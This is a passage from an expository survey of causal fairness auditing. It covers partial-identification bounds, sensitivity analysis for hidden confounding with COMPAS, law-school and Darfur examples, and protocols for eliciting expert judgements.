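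They suggest that a fall in entropy would show that the data support a restriction and a rise would show the opposite, but their own results are a good reason not to use entropy this way. On the Adult records, the entropy for A and the variables it affects rose from 0.65 to 0.76 under a set of restrictions that included the sensible assumption that a person's job does not cause their sex. In the invented data, forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ lowered the same score from 0.61 to 0.26 by making X₁ a cause of A.

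### Guarding against the worst graph

An average can hide the graphs in which a classifier is most unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the highest and lowest counterfactual predictions across the possible sets of variables that the protected attribute, A, affects. If A may or may not affect each of k variables in a person's description, there are 2^k such sets. The method sorts variables much as Zuo and colleagues do, but needs only the part of the graph around A. It then changes some of the classifier's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to keep both extremes within a tolerance and lose as little accuracy as possible.

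In a simulation with 20 variables, Su and colleagues calculated a range of possible unfairness for each of four groups of people. All four ranges contained the true value, but three also contained zero. For one group, the true value was 0.211 and the range was −0.023 to 0.232, so an auditor could not have told from the range alone whether there was any unfairness.

The repair reduced measured unfairness on the Adult records from 0.193 to 0.043, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. On COMPAS, unfairness fell from 0.232 to 0.048 and accuracy from 68.3% to 65.2%. Nobody knows the true graph for either dataset, so Su and colleagues picked a graph at random from those that matched the algorithm's output and treated it as the truth. This meant the "true" graph was always among the candidates.

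Their simulations with damaged graphs better test what happens when the list of graphs is wrong. They removed or reversed arrows, with error rates from 20% to 60%. All the methods they compared got worse, but theirs got worse more slowly.

Protecting against every graph becomes harder as the list grows. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of telling rejected applicants what to change so that they would be accepted whichever graph is true. In a deliberately difficult example with 20 graphs, they found advice for all 100 applicants if it had to work in 60% of the graphs, but for only 38 if it had to work in 90%. In another simulation, however, relaxing the requirement increased the number of people who received advice from 341 to 436 out of 1,000 but reduced the number for whom the advice worked from 251 to 184.

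The share of graphs in which a classifier is fair is not the probability that it is fair, unless somebody has judged how plausible each graph is. In Valério and colleagues' simulation without restrictions, A affected nothing in 61% of the graphs, so gradient boosting would have passed an audit that required fairness only in most graphs. Most of those graphs were included only because the data could not rule out a feature causing A.

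## Reporting a range of unfairness instead of a single figure

An auditor who can't settle on one causal model can report the results of every model that remains plausible. In the law-school example, the forbidden part of the 1.9-point change in the score was 0.8 points, assuming no hidden confounding. If the correlation between the errors can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6, the forbidden part ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

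Statisticians call this approach partial identification. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe it as a pair of searches. Among all the causal models that fit the data and satisfy the auditor's assumptions, one search finds the least unfairness and the other finds the most:

min Q(C) ≤ true unfairness ≤ max Q(C)

Q(C) is the unfairness under causal model C. Each assumption removes some models from the search, so it can narrow the range but never widen it. The confounding budget, p_max, is one such assumption.

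### Bounds for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the law school admits 50% of applicants in group 1 and 30% of those in group 0. The auditor wants to know what share of applicants would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group. There are only four types of applicant:

| Type | Decision in group 0 | Decision in group 1 | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always admitted | Admit | Admit | 0.3 − r |
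| Helped by being in group 1 | Reject | Admit | 0.2 + r |
| Hurt by being in group 1 | Admit | Reject | r |
| Never admitted | Reject | Reject | 0.5 − r |

We assume for now that A is unrelated to the errors, so each type is equally common in both groups. The school admits 50% of group 1, made up of the always-admitted and helped types, and 30% of group 0, made up of the always-admitted and hurt types. One number, r, remains unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 0.3 because no share can be negative.

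The decision would change for the helped and hurt types, whose combined share is 0.2 + 2r, so the unfairness is between 20% and 80%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives general formulas for such problems and shows that its bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or a stronger assumption. *PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the approach to path-specific effects.

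Now suppose an expert assumes that belonging to group 1 never causes anyone to be denied a place. Then r is zero, and the range narrows from 20–80% to exactly 20%.

"Never" is a strong claim, and one outreach programme for group 0 could make it false. A weaker assumption, called ε-limited harm, allows up to a share ε of people to respond the opposite way. If the expert allows 2%, the range is 20% to 24%. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) extends this idea to treatments and outcomes with several levels. In its example of study time and school grades, an expert might assume that at least 99.5% of students would do no worse studying more than ten hours a week than studying five to ten.

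The table shows what each assumption adds. The first two rows also suppose that half the applicants belong to each group.

| Assumptions | Share whose decision would change |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| Group 1 never costs anybody a place | 0 to 60% |
| A is unrelated to the errors | 20% to 80% |
| A is unrelated to the errors, and group 1 costs at most 5% a place | 20% to 30% |
| A is unrelated to the errors, and group 1 costs at most 2% a place | 20% to 24% |
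| A is unrelated to the errors, and group 1 never costs anybody a place | 20% |

The expert's assumption can't establish any unfairness by itself, as the second row shows. The minimum of 20% depends on A being unrelated to the errors, which is implausible for a file of applicants.

An expert's assumption can also conflict with the data. If an expert said that belonging to group 1 never *gains* anybody a place, 0.2 + r would have to be zero, which is impossible if A is unrelated to the errors. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the calculation then has no solution, and that the researcher should withdraw or revise the assumptions.

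### Sampling the models that fit

With more variables, there are too many types to list by hand. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use random sampling instead:

1. A causal discovery algorithm, FCI, produces a set of candidate graphs.
2. The researcher removes graphs that conflict with domain knowledge.
3. For each remaining graph, the program represents everything unrecorded with hidden variables that have a limited number of states. The states determine how a person's recorded variables respond to one another, much like the four types of applicant. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, it is 17.
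4. The program gives each person a hidden state that fits their record, re-estimates how common the states are, and repeats. After a warm-up period, every round produces a complete model and one value for the unfairness.
5. The program pools the values from all the graphs, sorts them and reports the middle 95%.

The 20% to 80% range above includes every possible value, but this interval does not. In the last step, Rho and colleagues discard the most extreme 5% of the sampled values, even though the models behind them also fit the data. How often the program samples a value depends partly on its starting assumptions about the hidden states. In the law-school example, a program that mostly drew values of r near 0.15 would produce a narrow interval around 50%. Adding more applicants would not correct this, because their records contain no information about where r lies between 0 and 0.3.

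Pooling can also hide a whole graph's results. If 50 graphs contribute equally many values, each supplies 2% of the total. If one graph had much higher unfairness than the rest, all its values would fall in the top 2.5%, which the interval leaves out. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case, which seems safer for an audit.

### What the COMPAS intervals show

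Rho and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS risk scores from Broward County. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high, and grouped defendants by race (Black or other) and age (under or over 30). They used domain knowledge to rule out arrows between race, age and sex, and arrows from charges or prior offences to any of these. This left one graph for each protected attribute, so the example does not test how the method handles several graphs for the same attribute.

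They split each gap between groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through charges and prior offences, and a spurious effect from causes that the attribute and the score share. The table gives their 95% intervals in percentage points, but reverses the sign of their direct effect for age so that the three effects in each row add up to the gap.

| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap in high scores |
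|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants compared with others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 compared with under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |

The zeros for race follow from the final graph rather than from estimation. The graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so race can't affect the score in any model the program samples. The spurious effect must then equal the whole observed gap. The interval for the spurious effect is narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in estimating an ordinary difference between two groups, not uncertainty about causes.

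Valério and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite about records from the same county. In their graphs, they attributed the association between race and prior convictions to race. Their intervals were also narrow, but neither study's intervals allow for the possibility that the other's graphs are right.

Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair. For example, a scoring algorithm might infer where somebody lives and use that to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Whether to count such an association as unfair is a value judgement. They also describe the result as how much more likely a person would be to get a high score if they were Black. This can't be right, because changing a person's race has no effect on the score in their graph.

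The age result is less certain than it appears in the table, where being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 points. Elsewhere, Rho and colleagues estimate that moving from under to over 30 has a direct effect of −23.5 to 0.1 points. Averaged over all defendants, the direct effect is −0.4 to 9.8 points, mostly in the other direction. These calculations differ in which defendants they cover and what they hold fixed, but together they are weak evidence about the direction of the effect.

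### Limiting how strong the hidden causes can be

Two earlier methods give a range for each strength of hidden confounding. Schröder and colleagues use a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which limits how strongly a hidden cause can be related to the protected attribute. Suppose that people with a particular recorded background are split evenly between the two groups. With Γ = 2, learning a hidden fact about one of them, such as their birthplace, could raise the odds that they belong to group 1 to at most 2 to 1, or lower them to no less than 1 to 2. With Γ = 1, the hidden fact would not change the odds. The auditor can set separate limits for hidden causes shared with the mediators and those shared with the outcome.

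They break the direct, indirect and spurious effects into simpler parts. For each part that the data cannot determine, they find the highest and lowest possible values, then combine the results. The bounds are sharp, but they require the variables to fit a standard layout in which recorded background factors come first, then the mediators, then the outcome. Every hidden cause in this layout involves the protected attribute, so the bounds do not cover a hidden cause such as tutoring that is unrelated to group membership. The analysis by Kilbertus and colleagues does cover this case.

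Schröder and colleagues also trained a predictor to keep the worst values within a tolerance. They compared it with two others on simulated data with known hidden confounding:

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

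These are averages over five runs, and the second predictor's direct effect varied a lot between runs. In a separate study of US prison sentences for drug offences, an ordinary predictor predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case predictor predicted similar sentences for both groups. This result serves only as an illustration of the method, because nobody knows the true effects in those records and so its accuracy can't be checked.

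Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether patients who would die without a treatment are equally likely to receive it in each group. The counterfactual is going without treatment, so the auditor doesn't have to say what changing a person's race would mean.

In one example, 90 out of 100 patients would die if untreated, and doctors treat 50. At worst, the doctors treated all 10 patients who didn't need it, so 40 of the 90 who did need it were treated. At best, all 50 treated patients needed it. The treatment rate among patients who needed treatment is therefore between 44% and 56%. If doctors treated 70 out of 100 patients in another group with the same risk, the range for that group would be 67% to 78%. The ranges don't overlap, so access is unequal whatever unrecorded information the doctors used.

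This calculation requires an estimate of how many patients would die untreated. Byun and colleagues get it from records made before the treatment existed, and assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics faced the same risk afterwards. A new variant of a virus could make that assumption false. Byun and colleagues also assume that the recorded characteristics of patients who needed treatment stayed the same within each group.

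Researchers applied the method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using a US database with more than seven million confirmed cases. Few of the patients would have died without treatment, and the data couldn't rule out that doctors had treated nearly all of those few, or almost none. Without a limit on confounding, the ranges were too wide to be useful.

Byun and colleagues therefore added a parameter, γ. Among patients with identical records, it limits the ratio between the treatment rates of those who would die untreated and those who would not. When deaths are rare, the treatment rate for a group's patients who would die untreated lies roughly between the group's overall treatment rate divided by γ and that rate multiplied by γ. If the overall rate is 20% and γ is 1.11, the range is about 18% to 22%.

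The range for Black patients stayed below the range for white patients up to γ = 1.11, and below the range for Asian patients up to γ = 1.21. Diabetes, which the records include, corresponded to γ = 1.09. The difference between Black and white patients would therefore remain if a hidden factor were as influential as diabetes, but not if it were much stronger.

### Wrong labels and missing people

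Fawkes and colleagues apply partial identification to ordinary comparisons of groups, which can also depend on untestable assumptions. (Fawkes also led the work on selection and ignorability discussed earlier.) They consider three problems:

- **Proxy labels.** A company wants to predict how good employees are but only has their performance reviews, which may be biased. The sensitivity parameter is the share of labels that are wrong.
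- **Selection.** A bank knows who repaid only among people to whom it lent money. The parameter is the share of people missing from the data.
- **Outside policies.** A bank's separate system for setting interest rates affects who manages to repay. The parameter is the policy's average effect on the outcome.

They report checking 14 benchmark datasets and finding proxy labels in 69%, selection in 85%, outside policies in 85%, and all three in about 60%. (Those percentages fit 13 datasets, and their detailed list has only 12 with a real decision to study, but the problems are common on any of these counts.)

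Fawkes and colleagues trained a predictor on the Adult census records to satisfy equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. They measured violations by the larger of the two gaps. When they allowed 5% of the labels to be wrong and 5% of people to be missing from the data, the upper bound on the violation reached the highest possible value, so the predictor could have passed the test on the recorded data while being as unfair as the measure allows.

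Small errors can have such a large effect because error rates often depend on a few people. Suppose a file of 1,000 applicants contains 40 people in group 0 labelled "successful", of whom the software accepted 30 and rejected 10. The group's false negative rate is 25%. If the labels of the 30 accepted people (3% of the file) are wrong, only the 10 rejected people in the group were truly successful, and the rate is 100%.

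Fawkes and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets and calculated how unfair they could be as each problem got worse. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, was the most robust criterion. Approval rates don't depend on outcomes, so wrong labels can't affect them. Criteria that compare how often the predictions come true were the most fragile. But an auditor shouldn't choose demographic parity just because it is easier to measure, since whether equal approval rates are the right goal is a value judgement.

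They advise starting the analysis with few assumptions and then adding more, to see which ones the result depends on. They illustrate this with the COMPAS data, where the label records whether police caught somebody reoffending. They first assume that everyone the police caught had reoffended, but that the police missed some reoffenders. This gives a range for the false negative rate, the share of true reoffenders the software classed as low risk.

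Deleting one arrow from the graph, the one from people's characteristics to the label, reduces the range to a single number. Without that arrow, the reoffenders whom police catch are like a random sample of all reoffenders in their group, so the error rate among those caught is correct however many others the police missed. In reality, police probably catch more reoffenders in heavily policed neighbourhoods. An auditor who started with the graph without the arrow would report an exact figure and might never notice that it depended on assuming no such link.

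### When a wide range still gives a verdict

The width of a range matters less than which side of the tolerance it falls on. The law school's range of 20% to 80% is wide, but the school clearly fails if at most 10% of decisions may change. With a tolerance of 25%, the same range is inconclusive. The school would then pass only if r were at most 0.025, so the auditor could ask an expert whether more than 2.5% of applicants would lose a place by belonging to group 1. A narrow range can also be inconclusive. If the expert answered "at most 2%", the range would be 20% to 24%, which includes values on both sides of a 22% tolerance.

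A range may also show the direction of an effect but leave its size uncertain. If the first age interval for COMPAS is right, being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, but the effect could be very small or very large. The spurious effect of age is between −26 and 32 points, so its direction is unknown too.

When a range is too wide, the auditor needs to know why. The interval for race and COMPAS comes from sampling error, so more records would narrow it. The law school's range would stay at 20% to 80% even with a million more applicants, and only a further assumption or a different kind of data could narrow it.

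Comparing two systems can be easier than measuring either one. Suppose a lender doesn't know whether 40% of applicants would have repaid, because it refused them loans. Two algorithms make the same decisions about those people. Among the other 60%, the first algorithm is wrong for 10% and the second for 5%. The first algorithm's overall error rate is therefore between 6% and 46%, and the second's is between 3% and 43%. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the second algorithm's error rate is exactly 3 points lower, because each missing outcome affects both equally.

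Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a much more general result, with no restrictions on why outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates. They give a test of whether an existing algorithm could offer the best available trade-off between the two for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An auditor might therefore be able to show that a better algorithm exists without knowing how accurate the current one is. A related question arises in US employment law, where a justified selection procedure can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate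 interests.

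## How an expert can judge whether hidden confounding is plausible

In the earlier sensitivity analysis, the law school's path-specific verdict changed at a correlation of about 0.20 between two error terms. Few education experts have an opinion about correlations between error terms, so to ask an expert whether this one is plausible, the auditor has to explain what would have to be true of the students for it to exist.

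Suppose a single hidden cause produces the whole correlation. It explains a share s_G of the variation in grades that the model leaves unexplained, and a share s_L of the unexplained variation in test scores. If it pushes both in the same direction, the correlation is

p = √(s_G × s_L)

A hidden cause gives a correlation of 0.20 if it explains 20% of the unexplained variation in both variables, or 10% in one and 40% in the other.

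For a cause that students either have or don't have, such as private tutoring, the auditor can go further and calculate how large its effect would have to be. If a share m of students have a tutor, and tutoring raises a score by d standard deviations of its error term, it explains d² × m(1 − m) of the variation. To reach 20% for both grades and test scores, tutoring would need these effects:

| Students with a tutor | Rise needed in both grades and test scores |
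|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 standard deviations |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 2.1 |

A rise of 0.9 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of their group to ahead of about four-fifths of it. An education expert may well know whether tutoring has an effect that large.

The expert can then consider other candidates, such as the quality of the student's school, help from parents or a long illness. This is where it is easy to go wrong. If half of students have a tutor and tutoring raises both scores by 0.4 standard deviations, it explains 4% of the variation in each and contributes only 0.04 to the correlation. But five unrelated causes of that strength would bring it to 0.20. An expert could rightly dismiss every candidate on the list and still be wrong about the total. (Some causes, such as putting coursework ahead of test practice, subtract from it.)

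### Cornfield's argument about smoking

This way of reasoning comes from the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whose objections are collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), suggested that some inherited factor might cause both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied that year by calculating how common such a factor would have to be to account for the difference.

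Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that a factor X multiplies the risk of cancer by R. If a share m of smokers and a share n of non-smokers have X, then smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

[1 + m(R − 1)] / [1 + n(R − 1)]

If a hidden cause of cancer, X, is more common among smokers, it can make their risk at most m/n times that of non-smokers, however dangerous X is, where m and n are the shares of smokers and non-smokers who have X. To fully explain a ninefold risk, X must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 20% of non-smokers had X, 180% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. If 5% of non-smokers and 60% of smokers had it, X would have to multiply the risk of cancer by about 54.

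Cornfield and colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested". In a collection of commentaries on Cornfield by the statistician Milo Schield, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke cautions that the calculation shows only that it is hard to think of a likely factor, not that none exists. He adds that more candidates could explain a small risk ratio than a large one, although this doesn't mean that one of them does.

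A low breaking point can still be a useful warning. Several observational studies found that hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease, but later randomised trials found that it increased the risk. Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* that a sensitivity analysis would have shown that a hidden cause only weakly related to taking the therapy (an odds ratio of 1.13) could explain the apparent benefit. They note that some controversy about the therapy's effect remains.

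### Comparing hidden causes with recorded ones

An expert who can't say how strong a hidden cause is may still be able to judge it weaker than a measured variable. This comparison is called benchmarking. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for linear regression, which estimates an effect by fitting a straight-line equation.

They measure strength by partial R², the share of the remaining variation that an extra variable would explain:

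partial R² = (R² with the variable − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

A regression's R² is the share of the total variation in the outcome that it explains. If the recorded variables explain 60% of the variation in test scores and adding tutoring would raise this to 68%, tutoring would explain 8 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so its partial R² is 20%.

The robustness value is the partial R² that a hidden cause would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The auditor can calculate it from two numbers that regression software reports, the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients):

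f = t / √(degrees of freedom)

RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Cinelli and Hazlett's example concerns the attacks on villages in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. They used a survey of refugees to study whether suffering a physical injury in an attack changed people's attitudes towards peace. On an index from 0 to 1, injured people scored 0.097 higher in favour of peace than others from the same village with similar recorded characteristics. The t-value was 4.18, with 783 degrees of freedom, so

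f = 4.18 / √783 = 0.149

RV = ½ [√(0.0005 + 0.0893) − 0.0223] = 0.139

A hidden cause would have to explain 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes to eliminate the effect. Explaining 7.6% of each would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant.

The bombing was crude, and the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers. A sceptic could still object that people in the centre of a village were more likely to suffer injuries and might also have had different attitudes. Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as their benchmark, because the militia targeted women for sexual violence and gender was probably the most important influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury. Both figures are below 13.9%, so it could not eliminate the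 effect:

| Strength of hidden cause | Share of the original estimate left | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as gender | 77% | 3.44 |
| Twice as strong | 55% | 2.60 |
| Three times as strong | 32% | 1.63 |

The robustness value does not settle the question when one association is above it and the other below. In general, a hidden cause can eliminate the effect if

√(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) ≥ f

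where R²_Y and R²_D are its partial R² with the outcome and with the supposed cause. In the Darfur study, a hidden cause that explained 50% of the remaining variation in attitudes would need to explain only about 4.3% of that in injury. If it explained all the variation in attitudes, 2.2% would be enough.

In the law-school audit, grades are the supposed cause and test scores are the outcome. The auditor wants to know what would change the estimated effect of grades enough to alter the verdict, rather than what would remove the effect. The same formula with f = 0.2 gives a robustness value of about 18%. This is slightly below the 20% at the start of this section because Cinelli and Hazlett measure the hidden cause's relationship with test scores among students with the same grades.

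### When the comparison misleads

The obvious way to benchmark is to look up how strongly a recorded variable predicts the supposed cause and the outcome, and assume the same numbers for the hidden one. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can fail even if the expert is right that the two are equally strong. In their simulation, a recorded variable X and a hidden variable Z have identical effects on D and Y, and D has no effect on Y:

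D = X + Z + noise

Y = X + Z + noise

A regression that omits Z wrongly estimates the effect of D as 0.5. The obvious benchmark suggests that a hidden variable as strong as X would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, so the researcher would conclude that the effect is real.

The benchmark is too weak because leaving out Z also distorts the estimate for X. Among people with the same D, those with a high X tend to have a low Z, so the regression estimates X's effect on Y as 0.5 instead of 1. Z's actual partial R² is 50% with D and 33% with Y, but the obvious benchmark gives only 33% and 10%. Cinelli and Hazlett's method corrects for this and gives the right answer, zero. The free software that Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe in *sensemakr* includes the correction.

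No formula can correct a poor choice of benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that comparing hidden causes with a weak recorded variable makes a result look more robust than it is. They also decline to name a robustness value that is always high enough. In their view, a value of 15% is hard to call good news if nobody understands what determines the supposed cause, but more reassuring if the researcher knows that recorded variables determine it almost entirely. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also cautions that benchmarking can't rule out confounding.

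The law school model contains only A, grades and test scores, so A is the only recorded variable that could serve as a benchmark. But the auditor has no reason to think that group membership affects grades more than schooling does, and would have to collect more data or use another study with data on tutoring or family income.

Recording more variables would also help because, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out, a hidden cause creates bias only to the extent that the recorded variables don't already account for it. The paper suggests leaving out the recorded variables one at a time. If the estimate barely changes without an important one, such as income, the others probably account for most of its influence. An expert judging whether tutoring is a hidden confounder would then need to consider only how tutoring differs between students from similar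 families.

Recorded variables are often crude measures of the real confounder. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical studies with almost identical robustness values, 0.833 and 0.838. In the first, the recorded variable predicts the supposed cause more strongly. If that variable is an imperfect measure of a hidden confounder, the first study is more vulnerable, because adjusting for the recorded variable leaves more of the confounder's influence behind.

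Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking, which has become more concentrated among poorer Americans. They predicted who smoked from age, race, education and poverty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.61 for men and 0.65 for women in the early 1970s, and about 0.70 for both in 2015–16. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer from recent data are more sensitive to hidden confounding than estimates from older data. A law school that used parents' income as a rough measure of educational advantage would face the same problem if income strongly predicted grades.

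Cinelli and Hazlett's method can handle many weak causes. They prove that a group of hidden causes can bias the estimate no more than a single cause with the same total partial R². The expert therefore has to judge whether everything missing from the data, taken together, could explain 18% of the remaining variation. This is the right question, but it is harder to answer than the question about tutoring alone, and it covers causes that nobody has thought of.

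### Asking about something experts already know

Díaz and colleagues recommend choosing a quantity that experts can learn about from existing research. Their example is nifurtimox, a drug for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The researchers had records of patients over 30 years but had lost contact with more than 90% of those who had not taken the drug. Díaz and colleagues asked how often the infection disappears without treatment, rather than how different the missing patients were. If that rate was below 19%, they could conclude from the data that the drug worked. Earlier studies had found rates of about 5% in children and 2% in adults.

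The law-school audit estimated that one extra point in grades raises test scores by 0.6 points. At the breaking point, hidden causes have distorted this estimate by 0.2, so the verdict changes if the true effect is below 0.4 or above 0.8. The auditor can similarly ask an expert, "If better teaching raised a student's grades by one point, how much would their test score rise?" The expert could answer using trials of teaching programmes, without listing hidden causes or knowing what an error term is. The answer would be less reliable if the teaching also improved test scores directly.

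### Asking several experts

*Unsafe Injection Is Associated with Higher HIV Testing after Bayesian Adjustment* (Navadeh, Mirzazadeh and colleagues, 2020) shows why one expert is not enough. The researchers studied 601 people in San Francisco who injected drugs, to see whether those who shared or reused equipment were less likely to get an HIV test. The data did not record how much participants knew about HIV, so the researchers asked two experts how common poor knowledge was and how strongly it affected testing.

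The first expert's answers implied that about 5% of unsafe injectors had poor knowledge, while the second gave a range of 20% to 40%. Before the adjustment for knowledge, unsafe injectors were 0.96 times as likely as others to go untested, which was not a statistically clear difference. Adjusting with the first expert's answers changed the figure to 0.95, still not a clear difference. Adjusting with the second expert's answers changed it to 0.82, with a 95% range of 0.64 to 0.99. Navadeh and colleagues suspected the first expert of overconfidence, and their abstract gives only the second result. They acknowledge that at least one expert must be wrong and recommend asking more people.

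Formal elicitation protocols set rules for doing this. EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, says that researchers developed them to counter psychological biases and to manage how experts share and combine their judgements. It also says that suitable data should take priority over expert judgement alone. An audit could follow these steps:

1. Define the quantity. "Is there much confounding?" is too vague, whereas the question about better teaching has a numerical answer. Díaz and colleagues say that researchers should agree the plausible range before the analysis, so that nobody can choose one to suit the result.
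2. Prepare the experts. They declare their interests, list their evidence and practise on an unrelated question.
3. Elicit ranges separately, before anyone hears the others' numbers. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* asks for a range that is twice as likely to contain the true value as not, because people judge such ranges better than ones meant to be nearly certain.
4. Share the reasons. One expert may know of a trial that the others have missed.
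5. Combine the answers, and keep a record of the original ranges and the reasons for them.

The three best-known protocols differ mainly in the last two steps:

| Protocol | How experts share reasons | How the answers become one |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) | A facilitator leads a discussion of everyone's ranges | The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe |
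| Cooke's classical method | The calculation does not require discussion | A weighted average, with more weight for experts who did well on test questions |
| Delphi | Anonymous feedback between rounds, often without meeting | Experts revise their answers, and a formula combines them if they still disagree |

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the first two in detail. SHELF asks each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median (the value the truth is equally likely to be above or below), then the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes is meant to stop experts from fixing on one number and giving too narrow a range around it.

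Cooke's test questions have answers that the organisers know and the experts don't. For the law school, they might concern the results of tutoring trials that the experts haven't seen. Experts earn weight by giving narrow ranges that contain the truth as often as they should. Experts whose hit rate is far enough from what it should be get no weight. Williams and colleagues cite advice to use more than ten test questions, and a warning that ten are too few to show how reliable an expert's ranges are.

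The choice of protocol can affect the audit. Suppose three experts estimate a 5%, 10% and 45% chance that the true effect of grades is outside the range 0.4 to 0.8. Weighting the experts equally gives an average of 20%, but if Cooke's method gave them weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the average would be 34%. Whether a 20% or 34% chance of a wrong verdict is acceptable is a value judgement, so it shouldn't be left to the same experts by default.

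A study may also need different experts for different questions. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which combined earlier research on diet and body fat, asked five people with quantitative training about flaws within each study, and separately asked five subject specialists how relevant each study was. The experts discussed each study before giving their numbers independently, which reverses steps 3 and 4.

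No published fairness audit appears to have used SHELF, Cooke's method or Delphi to judge hidden confounding. Like much of this literature, *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) recommends consulting domain experts about the causal graph. The two experts in Kareem and Çeliktaş's study judged the arrows in a causal graph, not the strength of hidden causes.

Cost may be one reason, since UK government guidance quoted in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) calls formal elicitation "costly in time and resource". Drug companies still use it for some decisions. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis have used SHELF or a similar method to estimate a drug's chances of success. Elicitation needn't take months. For *Adjusting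 trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, 12 assessors gave their judgements in a single day. An auditor could save more time by calculating the breaking points first and asking only about the assumptions that could change the verdict.

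## How reliable expert judgements about causes are

Elicitation protocols can combine several experts' answers but can't make them correct. An auditor needs to know whether the experts are right as well as whether they agree.

The rate at which two experts disagree puts a lower limit on their average error rate. If they judge whether each arrow in a graph exists and differ on 20% of the arrows, one of them must be wrong about each of those, so their error rates average at least 10%. We can infer much less from agreement, because two experts who agree about every arrow could both be right about all of them or both be wrong about all of them.

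### Whether experts agree

For *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 people about a small medical network called Asia, which researchers often use to test causal methods. The network has eight arrows and eight variables, including smoking, lung cancer, tuberculosis and a visit to Asia. The participants read descriptions of the variables but didn't see the graph.

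Survey participants judged whether there was a direct effect between two variables, and in which direction. They also rated how strongly one variable influenced another by any route, on a scale from −10 to 10. For example, smoking causes shortness of breath only through disease, so a participant could correctly say there was no direct effect and still give the pair a high score.

The answers varied widely. Some people gave extreme scores to almost everything, and people agreed much more about some pairs of variables than others. But Lin and colleagues plotted the scores without their signs, so answers of 10 and −10 look the same even though they give opposite directions. The researchers report no accuracy scores. The survey recorded nothing about the participants, so it isn't clear how many had medical training.

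Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, worked with people who clearly knew the subject. They invited 20 patients, health workers, researchers, health-service managers and industry representatives to draw graphs of how online consultations affect English primary care. The researchers also drew graphs from the published literature. For the effect on hospital use, one group's graph and the researchers' graph contained 15 confounders between them:

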